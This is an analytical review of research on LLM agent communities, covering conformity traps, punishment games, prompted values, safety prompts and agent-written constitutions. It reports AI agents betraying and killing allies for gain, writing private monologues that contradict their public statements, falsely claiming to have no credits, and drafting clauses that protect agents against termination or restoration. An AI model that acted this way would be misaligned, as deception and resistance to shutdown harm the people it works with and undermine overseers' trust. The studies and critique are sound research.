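Here m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. In an invented example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If everyone else holds the second opinion, this falls to 3%. A group that starts out agreeing on the second opinion will therefore keep it for a very long time, even though every member is biased towards the first. With this β, a group can get trapped in this way if its members would choose the first opinion less than about 74% of the time when evenly divided, but a stronger preference will move the group to the first opinion.

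Both cases occurred in groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3. From an even start, the groups always ended up favouring gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of the 50 agents started out favouring classification by biological sex, nearly all runs ended with that view. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a starting majority could trap groups on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

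They also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. On gender, 35 such agents moved the group of 50 to the opposite opinion, which it kept after they were removed. On energy, even 225 could not change the group's opinion permanently. In some other cases, a minority of less than 10% was enough for a lasting change.

De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group misaligned, meaning that it holds an opinion its members would otherwise reject, not that the opinion is morally wrong. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments, so the experiment measures conformity to the majority. A debate might give members of a trapped group a reason to leave the majority, or it might trap the group more firmly, since discussion can itself push moral judgements in one direction.

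The contrast between the two questions suggests where the naming game is a useful guide to moral agreement. Agents that firmly reject torture are unlikely to drift into approving it. On questions where a model leans only slightly one way, its starting position and the behaviour of others can decide the verdict, and these are the questions people would want to ask a panel. Suppose M stood for telling Ana's friend about the affair and Q for staying silent. If the agents had no strong view and mainly tried to match one another, all 24 could end up advising Ana to tell, although none of them cared about honesty or about her friend.

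A single agent that refuses to change its verdict might also have decided the outcome. That agent could be an attacker, it could have instructions that forbid it to recommend silence, or it could have noticed something the others missed. The final vote looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to rerun the discussion without that agent, or with a different agent holding firm for the opposite verdict.

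### Norms that cost something to follow

Following a moral norm often means giving something up, which agents in the naming game never have to do. Some experiments do require it. In one by Vallinder and Hughes, which Anagnou and Salge review, twelve agents decide over twelve rounds how much to donate to one another. The half that earns more survives, and new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. When agents could spend some of their earnings to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and earned somewhat more, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

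Other experiments use a public goods game, in which each agent decides how much to pay into a common pool that benefits everyone. The group does best if all contribute, but each agent does better by keeping its money. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could spend one token to make another agent lose three. Punishing a free-rider helps the group but costs the punisher, so each agent does better if others do it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some ordinary models.

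In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions, but Bin Tareaf found that it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine language models for which a comparison was possible. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment and didn't change in the two models that never punished. Horiguchi and colleagues, whose work Anagnou and Salge also review, saw something similar when they prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all agents cheated, and those who punished cheating were punished for it.

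In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents can punish one another and vote on a community norm, and the whole population can die out. With some of the models, populations collapsed early regardless of the norm they started with.

A group's ability to agree on a letter is thus a poor guide to whether it can sustain a norm that requires sacrifice from its members. Even in experiments on such norms, the sacrifices are numbers in a prompt. Anagnou and Salge object that the experimenters usually supply the goal too, for instance by telling agents to end with as many units as possible, so the results largely follow from the scoring rules. They would rather study agents such as one that buys supplies for a firm, which is instructed to get a good deal but trained to be helpful to the seller, and has no score for weighing the two aims. They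 add that researchers should record what such agents do, because an agent that others punish may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before.

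## Communities whose members are given values of their own

In the naming game, agents with no preference between the letters settled on whichever one their shared habits favoured. Agents that hold values should be harder to sway. De Marzo and colleagues' experiments suggest this, since their groups strongly preferred renewable energy and chose it from every starting point. Other teams have written a value or a moral rule into every agent's instructions. This changed how the groups behaved, but some values made a group more fragile, and a group could also hold together around a practice that few people would call good.

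### Schwartz's circle of values

Two of the teams took their values from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who argued in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the goal behind each value, and *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ten into four groups.

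| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
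| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle, so the last row of the table adjoins the first. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action often serves both. For example, a promotion serves both achievement and power by giving a manager success and control over people. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one usually gets in the way of the other. An adviser committed to benevolence would ask what is best for Ana's friend, while one committed to power might point out that the secret gives Ana a hold over the unfaithful partner.

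These are only tendencies. In survey data from 49 cultural groups that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, people who care about controlling resources also tend to care about achievement (a correlation of 0.33) and to care less about equality and justice (−0.43). Benevolence here is narrower than in ordinary speech and covers only people one knows well, so a benevolent group could treat strangers badly without giving up its value.

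### Two rules each for a constitution

Huang and colleagues tested whether a mixture of values helps agents govern themselves. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, in groups of 4, 10 or 30. Some groups had no assigned values. In others, every member's values came from the same quarter of Schwartz's circle, and in the mixed groups they came from all four quarters. Some agents held one value and others held two. The two were neighbours on the circle, because opposed values would have made an agent's character contradictory.

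The agents' personas came from stories about ethical dilemmas. The researchers generated 84 dilemmas, and a person marked which of Schwartz's values each one involved. One model wrote a story about each dilemma to reflect the marked value, and a second model removed the implausible stories. An agent then read a story and described the values it found there, as people might when they look back on an experience. One agent's persona, for example, emphasizes staying true to oneself when criticized.

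The agents spent 25 rounds inviting one another to private conversations on any topic. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community and could comment on the others' proposals. They didn't vote, so the resulting "constitution" is a collection of proposals and not an agreement.

Agents without assigned values mostly made polite small talk, while those with values talked about ethics and government and sought out others who shared their values. When each agent held only one value, the groups split into close circles with few links between them. Agents with two values provided more of those links.

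The researchers sorted the proposed rules by the political philosopher whose ideas they resembled. In the groups without values, nearly 90% of the rules were "Rousseauian", appealing to cooperation and social harmony. In the groups with values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were "Lockean" rules about individual rights and fair procedures. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose "Hobbesian" rules about hierarchy and order.

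Giving agents values thus made their proposals slightly less uniform. The other groups were probably near-unanimous because of the model's training, since an agent favors some values over others even when it is assigned none. When Zhang and colleagues gave a different model, GPT-4o, a standard values questionnaire without assigning it a value, it scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence and 3.2 for power.

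Huang and colleagues report no significance tests and don't say how many rules they compared. If each side were a single group of 30 agents, the gap between 90% and 80% would be six rules out of 60, which could easily be chance. They also surveyed the agents' values every five rounds, and they state in the abstract that diversity makes values more stable. That finding would bear most directly on whether values make a group more stable, but the results section has no figures for it.

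The abstract also reports that extreme diversity causes instability. But in the text, the researchers' "emergence" scores, which combine conversational depth, rule quality and resilience, rise steadily from groups without values to uniform groups and then to fully mixed ones. The text also describes a plateau beyond about 30 agents, although no group was larger than 30. The study is a reasonable source of hypotheses about diversity, but it doesn't establish the level at which diversity becomes harmful.

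### A town that can barely feed everyone

Zhang and colleagues used a harsher measure of stability, which was whether the community stays alive. Their simulated town, CIVA, starts with 25 residents running on GPT-4o. A resident consumes about one unit of resources a day and dies when it can't pay. It starts with enough for roughly a week. To earn more, it works in one of three factories, each of which divides its output equally among its workers. A factory with n workers produces

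capacity × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

The three capacities add up to 25 units a day. If the factories were the same size and the residents were spread evenly among them, the factories would produce about 16.7 of the 25 units the residents need. One merged factory with all 25 workers would produce 24.9. The town can therefore almost support its whole population, but only if the residents organise mergers, which require workers to contribute their own resources.

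Residents can also explore, send messages, give gifts, create new residents or attack one another. An attack has a 50% chance of success if the attacker and victim are equally rich, 73% if the attacker has one unit more and 95% if it has three more. A successful attacker takes everything the victim owns, and the victim dies. A failed attack has no effect, so a resident that cares only about itself has little reason not to attack.

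The researchers had GPT-4o write two short prompts for each of Schwartz's values, one embracing it and one rejecting it. When every resident received the same prompt, rejecting benevolence or security quickly led to collapse, while embracing either stabilised the town. Embracing power or stimulation kept the population low. Embracing tradition also reduced it somewhat, and rejecting tradition produced a brief boom. Conformity made almost no difference.

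To measure how close a town was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues started towns with between 3 and 33 residents and recorded whether they tended to grow or shrink at each size. About half of the residents in these runs received the prompt. A town usually returns to a certain large population after small losses, but tends to die out if it falls below a lower threshold. The difference between these two sizes is the number of residents the town can lose before it is likely to collapse.

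| Prompt | Distance to collapse, in residents |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |

The town became more fragile when its residents rejected power, although embracing power was harmful too. The residents who rejected it insisted so firmly on equality that they had little incentive to expand the town. A designer therefore can't assume that removing a value that seems bad will improve the group.

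The researchers also varied the share of residents with a given prompt from 0 to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points. Effects often appeared suddenly. According to the main text, the average population changed sharply when about 25% of residents rejected benevolence or about 75% embraced power. According to the appendix, the change for benevolence came at around 50%, and towns with power prompts were close to extinction at that same share. With 15 residents per town and only three runs per setting, the experiment was too small to locate a threshold. The threshold also differs in kind from the critical mass of a committed minority, because residents who reject benevolence kill the others instead of converting them.

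### From gifts to betrayal

The logs contain examples of how benevolence affected the way residents treated each other. In a town that embraced it, residents 6 and 19 exchanged small gifts to strengthen their bond. In a town that rejected it, resident 9 asked resident 12 to consider a factory merger and gave it a gift to strengthen their alliance. Later, resident 12 still counted resident 9 among its key allies and thanked it for their alliance. Resident 9 replied that they should discuss a merger to secure their future, then attacked resident 12 with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

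GPT-5 counted seven kinds of behaviour in the logs, including betrayal, deception and cooperation. Betrayal was more common where more residents embraced power (a correlation of 0.87) and less common where more rejected it (−0.87). Less predictably, cooperation rose with the share of residents who embraced tradition (0.93), and sycophancy rose with the share who embraced benevolence (0.79).

Zhang and colleagues stress that they changed only the agents' values and gave no further instructions. But the prompt that rejects benevolence tells the agent to be indifferent to others' needs, "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being". This adds selfishness as well as removing benevolence. Because an agent also loses nothing when its attack fails, betrayal is close to the expected result. A prompt that removed concern for others without adding self-interest would better test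 what benevolence contributes.

The two prompts also differ greatly in strength. The prompt to embrace benevolence raised GPT-4o's questionnaire score from 5.5 to 5.9, while the prompt to reject it lowered the score to 1.2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a town is fragile if many of its agents reject benevolence, but weaker evidence that adding benevolence to an already agreeable model makes the town more stable. The second claim has some support, since the average population was nearly twice as large when all residents embraced benevolence as when 75% did.

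The general pattern also appeared with a Mistral model, and the effect of benevolence persisted in towns with 100 residents. Zhang and colleagues caution that scarcity makes cooperative values unusually important in CIVA. In a rich world with courts and police, indifference to others might do much less damage.

### Personal rules beside a group rule

In CIVA, an agent's values stay fixed because the program repeats them in the agent's prompts. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* lets agents revise theirs. The agents fish in a shared lake, and each starts with a personal rule, which may be altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"). In every round, an agent decides how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount, and may pay to punish another agent. It also updates its personal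 rule, proposes a rule for the whole community, and votes on the proposals. The winning rule then appears in every agent's prompt.

Nobody tells the agents how fishing affects the lake. If R fish remain after the harvest and the lake can hold K, the number that grow back is

r × R × (1 − R/K)

Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. At that level, if K were 100, a harsh lake with r = 0.2 would produce 5 new fish a round, and a rich lake with r = 0.6 would produce 15. The community fails if it empties the lake or if even one agent starves, so fishing too little can also make it fail.

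In the harsh lake, communities running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Communities on smaller models failed early whatever their starting rule. In the rich lake, communities on smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to eat. DeepSeek-R1 communities often survived to the 50-round limit, while those on Claude and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds with either kind of rule.

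In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish starting rules accounted for only 2%. In the harsh lake, the starting rules had no significant effect across all models taken together, though they mattered for some. A personal value that an agent receives once, and may then revise, thus had much less influence than the underlying model.

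The group rule had a clearer effect. In tests with three models, communities lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither see how others were doing nor vote on a rule. Seeing and imitating successful neighbours raised this only to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. The figures imply that communities with both lasted about 23 rounds. Imitation therefore seems to have weakened the benefit of voting, perhaps because agents copied neighbours whose large catches were about to empty the lake. Results also varied by model, and with voting alone, GPT-4o communities lasted 16.7 rounds while the other two models' communities averaged 32.3.

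These results don't show how much punishment contributed. Cooperation did fade faster after the researchers switched punishment off, but the agents in that test followed simple formulas and were not language models. Language models may respond differently, since Bin Tareaf found that punishment lowered contributions among several of them.

### When prosocial agents survive among selfish ones

A community may also contain agents with rival values. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) put four moral types into a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. Universal agents help everyone. Reciprocal agents help those who show similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents help their relatives and treat everyone else as a means to an end, and selfish agents help nobody. Each run began with two agents of each type, all using GPT-5-mini. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share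 food, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parents' type.

The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had a living member after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
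| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. When food was plentiful and the types were visible, kin-focused agents did best by accepting help from universal agents and spending the surplus on their own children. Scarce food favoured reciprocal agents, who shared food within a coalition and kept free-riders out. They also did well when there was less time to talk, because they could see at once whom to trust.

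Universal agents did best when nobody could see the others' types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and withheld help. Universal agents couldn't make this mistake, and their behaviour was easy to read, so they soon found partners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unconditional help is beneficial when judging others is difficult. They also cite the runs in which agents had less time to talk as support, but reciprocal agents survived more often in those.

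Most settings had four runs, so a difference between two survivals and three is a single run. The design also handicaps selfish agents. Newborns are so weak that they typically need food from their parents, and selfish parents by definition give them none, so selfish lineages would often die out even if nobody cooperated against them. Selfish agents therefore did poorly partly because of how selfishness was defined, although they also harmed themselves by attacking one another when food was scarce. The comparison between universal and reciprocal agents is more informative, since both types care for their children.

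### Safety instructions that left coercion unchallenged

Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, argues that giving every agent in a group stronger moral instructions can do harm. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, describes an experiment in which four agents running on Llama 3.3 spent seven simulated days in a closed facility. The topics grew more uncomfortable, from introductions to sexual disclosure and a vote on expelling a member. On each turn, an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue.

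The agents received no safety instructions, Meta's standard safety prompt, or that prompt plus six moral principles and an order to check every message against them. Fukui then calculated two scores from the frequency of monologues and of certain keywords:

- collective pathology = monologues + sexual words − protective words
- dissociation = monologues + protective words − sexual words

Each term is standardised, so 0 is average. Stronger instructions had no consistent effect on collective pathology, but they increased dissociation by 1.2 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the language and on whether a hidden filter was removing one agent's sexual remarks.

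The second score is a poor measure of harm. Safety instructions are supposed to produce more protective words and fewer sexual ones, and both changes raise the dissociation score. Fukui also designed the score after seeing the data. The increase in monologues is better evidence of a problem, because an agent gives up its turn to speak when it writes one. In a sample of early runs with the strongest instructions and the hidden filter, a reader classified 67% of monologues as contradicting what the agent had just said in public. One agent affirmed the group's commitment to responsible action, then wrote privately that it was embarrassed and unsure whether to be truthful. The comparable English runs without safety instructions contained no such cases. Someone who read only the public messages would overestimate how much these agents agreed.

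In a second paper with the same main title, Fukui (2026) varied how many agents in a group of ten received prompt instructions to refuse coercion and protect the vulnerable. An authority figure in the facility gradually introduced sexual pressure and punished those who resisted. The table shows the average collective pathology score over 15 runs.

| Agents with the safety prompt | English | Japanese |
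|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | 1.00 |

The English results support the idea that moral commitments steady a group, and two committed agents out of ten made a considerable difference. In Japanese, the same intervention was associated with higher pathology. Fukui attributes this to the form of the protective messages. In Japanese, whether or not the agents had the safety prompt, about 89% of these messages were appeals to group harmony, such as "let's support each other", which sound caring but don't tell anyone to stop. In English, such appeals made up 41%, and between 21% and 27% of the messages defended a particular person.

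The Japanese result is much less certain than the English one. The difference between groups where no agents had the prompt and groups where all of them did was only moderately significant (p = 0.038). According to the abstract, all four studies in the paper were preregistered, but according to the text, this one was not. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the Japanese-speaking agents received the safety prompt in English or in translation. In a later study in the same paper, the benefit in English appeared in all three models tested, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

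The score may also mislead. In groups where every agent had the safety prompt, 74% of the Japanese-speaking agents refused when the authority figure demanded intimacy, compared with 37% of the English-speaking ones. By that measure, the Japanese groups did better. Their monologues were concentrated at the moment when sexual themes first came up, which Fukui reads as avoidance but could also be caution. Since the score counts keywords, an agent that names a sexual demand while objecting to it may also count as contributing sexual content.

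These experiments show that an instruction to protect people can produce supportive talk without effective opposition, even in English. In English-language groups where every agent had the safety prompt, up to 75% refused at the early stages, but the refusal rate fell from 11% to 2% near the end, as agents objected in principle and then went along with concrete decisions. The experiments don't show that moral instructions generally make groups worse.

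### Values from a prompt and values from training

All these studies gave agents their values through prompts. The underlying models had already acquired other tendencies in training, which could conflict with the prompted values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompting produces temporary biases and that their results don't show how a model trained to hold the same values would behave.

The distinction helps to explain why a prompt transformed the town in CIVA but had little effect at the lake. CIVA's program repeats the value every time a resident thinks, speaks or acts. The fishing agents read their starting rule once and then rewrote it in response to events, so the model's own tendencies had more influence. The hunter-gatherers also relied on their program to keep their behaviour consistent with their values. A judge model could identify an agent's moral type from its behaviour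 with 89% accuracy when the agent had all its components, including a step for checking its plans against its type. Accuracy fell to 67% without the added memory, planning and reflection.

A trained value could hold without reminders and would be harder for another agent to argue away, but training doesn't guarantee this. GPT-4o's high score for benevolence came from its training, and a two-sentence prompt reversed it. If an operator can do the same to some of the agents in an open network, those agents' good training does little to protect the others.

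To separate the two sources, researchers could train one set of agents to be benevolent, prompt another set to reach the same questionnaire score, and place both in CIVA. They could then stop repeating the prompt, or instruct some agents in each group to reject benevolence. If the trained agents kept cooperating while the prompted ones gradually stopped, that would be good evidence that the community depended on the agents' values rather than on constant reminders.

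### Stability around a bad norm

Values that reliably keep a group stable may still not be good. These studies mostly measure whether a community survives, and survival can depend on conduct that its members would have reason to resent. In the easiest setting, for example, kin-focused hunter-gatherers did best and kept their families stable by exploiting agents that helped everybody.

A value can also improve one measure while worsening another. In CIVA, embracing tradition increased cooperation and made the distribution of resources more equal, raising the fairness score from 0.5 to 0.7. But it also lowered the population, because residents were slow to accept newcomers. Whether to encourage tradition therefore depends on whether someone cares more about equality or about having as many residents as possible. The simulation can show this trade-off, but it can't establish which choice is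 right.

Fukui gives a clinical example of a group that is cohesive and wrong. After one member of a therapy group has mistreated another, Takeshi, a facilitator can say that everyone should get along, or can tell the offender that what he did to Takeshi was wrong. Saying that everyone should get along keeps the group calm but lets the mistreatment continue. A measure that rewarded harmony would rate this response above confronting the offender, even though confronting him protects Takeshi, because it threatens the group's cohesion.

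The same could happen to Ana. Ten advisers committed to conformity might all tell her to stay silent because the news would upset people and break up a couple. Their verdict might stay the same even if they spoke in a different order, debated at length or were joined by a newcomer who disagreed. It would then pass every test designed to detect the accidental agreement found in the naming game, but if Ana followed their advice, her friend would still buy a house with a man who is deceiving her.

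A better test would challenge the group in two ways. Researchers could first add agents that merely repeat the opposite verdict, and a steady group should ignore them. They could then add an agent that reports a harm nobody has mentioned, such as the friend's plan to put her savings into the house. A group with good values should then reconsider, and failing to do so would show that it is too stable.

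## Agents that draft their own rules

Huang and colleagues gave agents values, and the agents proposed rules for their community but never voted on them or had to live by them. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents adopt rules by vote in the middle of a game, then compared the results with those under rules that an automated search had found and the agents could not change. The comparison tests whether agents do better under rules they have agreed on than under rules that come from outside, such as the written principles in Constitutional AI.

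### A public goods game with four players

One of the three settings is a public goods game. Suppose four players each receive 10 tokens. The program multiplies whatever they put into a common pool by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all four. A player can also spend one token to make another player lose three.

| What happens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
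| All four contribute everything | 15 | |
| Three contribute, one keeps its tokens | 11.25 | 21.25 |
| The three contributors then spend a token each to punish the fourth | 10.25 | 12.25 |
| Nobody contributes | | 10 |

A player gains by free-riding because each token it contributes returns only 0.375 tokens to it. If all three contributors punish the free-rider, it ends up with fewer than the 15 tokens it would have had by contributing.

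Niranjani and colleagues used six players and 40 rounds. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player, which gave the agents another reason to keep their tokens. In the second setting, a gridworld, two teams gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects and could attack or rob one another. In the third, a trading market, each agent needed goods that others held, and no agent knew what the others needed. The overseer removed the weakest performer in these settings too.

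### Voting on rules and searching for them

All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments. The agents then voted, and an amendment passed if it had more votes for than against. The program added the adopted rules to every agent's prompt. Niranjani and colleagues had switched off the debate phase, so the agents voted without discussing the proposals, although the researchers call this process deliberation.

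The evolutionary search took place before the game and started from a blank constitution. A language model wrote variants, and the program ran a simulation under each variant and scored the result. The better variants became the starting point for new ones. Three populations of constitutions developed separately and occasionally exchanged members. After 30 iterations, the researchers stopped changing the resulting constitution and gave it to new groups of agents.

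The score, called stability, is

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm

Productivity means progress on the projects, average wealth or trading goals met, depending on the setting. The overseer's removals made survival the same in every run of a setting, so the differences in the table come from productivity and harm. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Setting | No constitution | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
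|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading market | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly performed best in the first two settings. Rules chosen by vote outperformed having no rules in the public goods game, but their lead in the gridworld was not statistically significant. In the trading market, none of the differences was significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the two traders need, so a general rule adds little.

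The search had large advantages over the voting agents. Its prompt contained the scoring formula, which theirs didn't, and it could try out many constitutions. Its rules also applied from the first turn, while the voting agents played the first ten turns without any rules.

### When contributing harms the group

The evolved constitution for the public goods game requires agents to contribute all 10 tokens each round, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less, and announce that they will contribute in full. The search found these rules with a multiplier of 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the rules. At 0.75, if all agents contribute 10 tokens, each gets back only 7.5, so the group does best if nobody contributes.

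| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules went from best to worst because the agents kept contributing after their contributions had stopped helping anyone. The voting agents could see the multiplier and write rules to suit it.

The rising scores in the other two columns don't show that those agents adapted. Productivity is average wealth divided by what full contribution would earn, which falls from 15 tokens a round to 7.5. An agent that always keeps its tokens would therefore score higher at 0.75.

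The middle row raises a further doubt. At a multiplier of 1.0, the group gets back exactly what it pays in, so contributions can't change average wealth. Yet rules by vote led by 0.043, almost as much as the 0.048 at 1.5. Something other than cooperation must explain the lead at 1.0, and it may also explain much of the lead at 1.5.

### Penalties that nobody could impose

None of the 30 constitutions written by vote included an instruction for agents to pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues think this omission explains much of the evolved rules' advantage. They also think a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members.

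Their own data give little support to the first claim. No agent spent a punishment token in any run of the public goods game, even under the evolved rules, so the punishment rule could have worked only as a threat. The plain instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough. Using punishment might not have helped either. Bin Tareaf's experiments and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) both found that punishment lowered language models' contributions. In the latter, the drop was small but occurred at every model size tested.

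The second claim is also too general. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people voluntarily moved to groups with sanctions. The choice seems to vary among language models. *PAVE* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o agents joined an institution that punished free-riders, while reasoning models chose one without enforcement and exploited it.

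The voting agents included penalties in 29 of the 30 constitutions, typically cutting an offender's share of resources by 5% or 10%. But they relied on the overseer or the simulation itself to impose these penalties, and neither could. Under the highest-scoring constitution for the public goods game, contributions below 1% or above 10% of a player's wealth were to be "automatically adjusted". Nothing in the program adjusted them, so each agent read the rule and decided for itself whether to comply.

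One idea in the philosophy of language is that a promise is defective if the speaker can't keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The penalties the agents had agreed on were defective in the same way, because no agent had the power to carry them out.

### A constitution for an AI nation

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) gave agents more room to argue. They asked the agents to write a constitution for an AI nation in a virtual world. They ran 40 sessions with models from six families, with one model playing all the parts in each session. The debaters were an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. A neutral secretary kept the record, and half the sessions added an authoritarian called the Hegemon.

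Each debater first drafted three or four articles alone. The secretary pooled the drafts without names, the debaters commented on them, and the secretary summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Each debater then made a final argument, the secretary wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on each clause.

The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses. Every session prohibited "digital slavery", and 38 had rules about terminating an agent. Many guaranteed a minimum of computing power. One clause limited self-replication to 2% of an agent's computing allocation per day. Only 13 sessions mentioned humans.

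Ricaud and Galushko sorted the clauses into 11 themes with another model's help and judged their legal relevance by comparing them with human law, relying on their own reading. Two raters who independently coded 100 clauses chose the same theme 64% of the time. The sessions had a core of about six themes in common, including due process and protection for vulnerable agents. But the task prompt called for rights, obligations, red lines and protection for vulnerable groups, so some of this overlap came from the prompt.

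To measure originality, the researchers converted every clause into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then calculated each clause's average distance from the five nearest passages in each of two collections. One collection contained 187 national constitutions and three human rights documents, and the other contained five texts on digital rights and AI regulation. Clauses on equality were closest to human law, and clauses on sharing computing power were farthest from it. The measure is sensitive to vocabulary, so replacing "property" with "processing cycles" can make an old idea look new.

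Ricaud and Galushko also read the clauses on four topics closely and found mostly familiar legal ideas in technical language, with the hard questions left open. Several clauses require an agent's consent before anyone restores it to an earlier version, but none specifies whether that consent still binds the restored version. Of the 49 clauses on self-modification, 41 make it a right, but the agents never distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting their own goals.

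Debate didn't make the clauses more original, though it slightly changed how often each theme came up. Speaking order mattered here too. The digital rights expert always spoke first, because its file came first alphabetically, and it supplied 36% of the clauses that could be traced to a debater, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. The Hegemon had no measurable effect on the texts, and with two of the models it voted for every clause.

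Enforcement was again the weak point. Of the 86 clauses on termination, 27 require due process or a judicial procedure without specifying who would judge. This omission had no consequences in the study because no agent was subject to the text.

### Fifteen days under a constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents who had to live under a set of rules. Each town ran for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents earn credits, which they need to restore their energy, and die if their energy runs out.

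Each town started with the same five articles:

- Agents may amend the constitution if 70% of them vote in favour.
- Every agent must take part in public life and vote with independent judgement.
- An agent's standing depends on its contribution, and claims of progress need verifiable evidence.
- Agents may change their identity but stay responsible for what they did before.
- Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements, with evidence, to the others.

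The crime figures below come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | New articles | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 15 | 352 | 3 |

These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference between the towns is large.

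The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a requirement that public research claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. Later articles covered matters such as accountability for wagers.

Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles that the agents themselves had added. The crime figures cover violence, theft and arson, which the researchers had prohibited in the prompts and tool descriptions and which the five original articles don't mention. The Claude town's clean record is therefore evidence that its agents followed the researchers' rules, but it doesn't show whether they followed their own.

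The GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote, although the second of the original articles makes participation a duty. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. That rate is hard to reconcile with the duty of independent judgement, especially since their prompt told them not to vote for everything, though they may have liked nearly every proposal.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed fraud. In 18 messages, agents asked others for help and claimed to have no credits left, while credit records showed they still had some. This number overstates how often it happened, because the same false claim sent to five agents counted five times.

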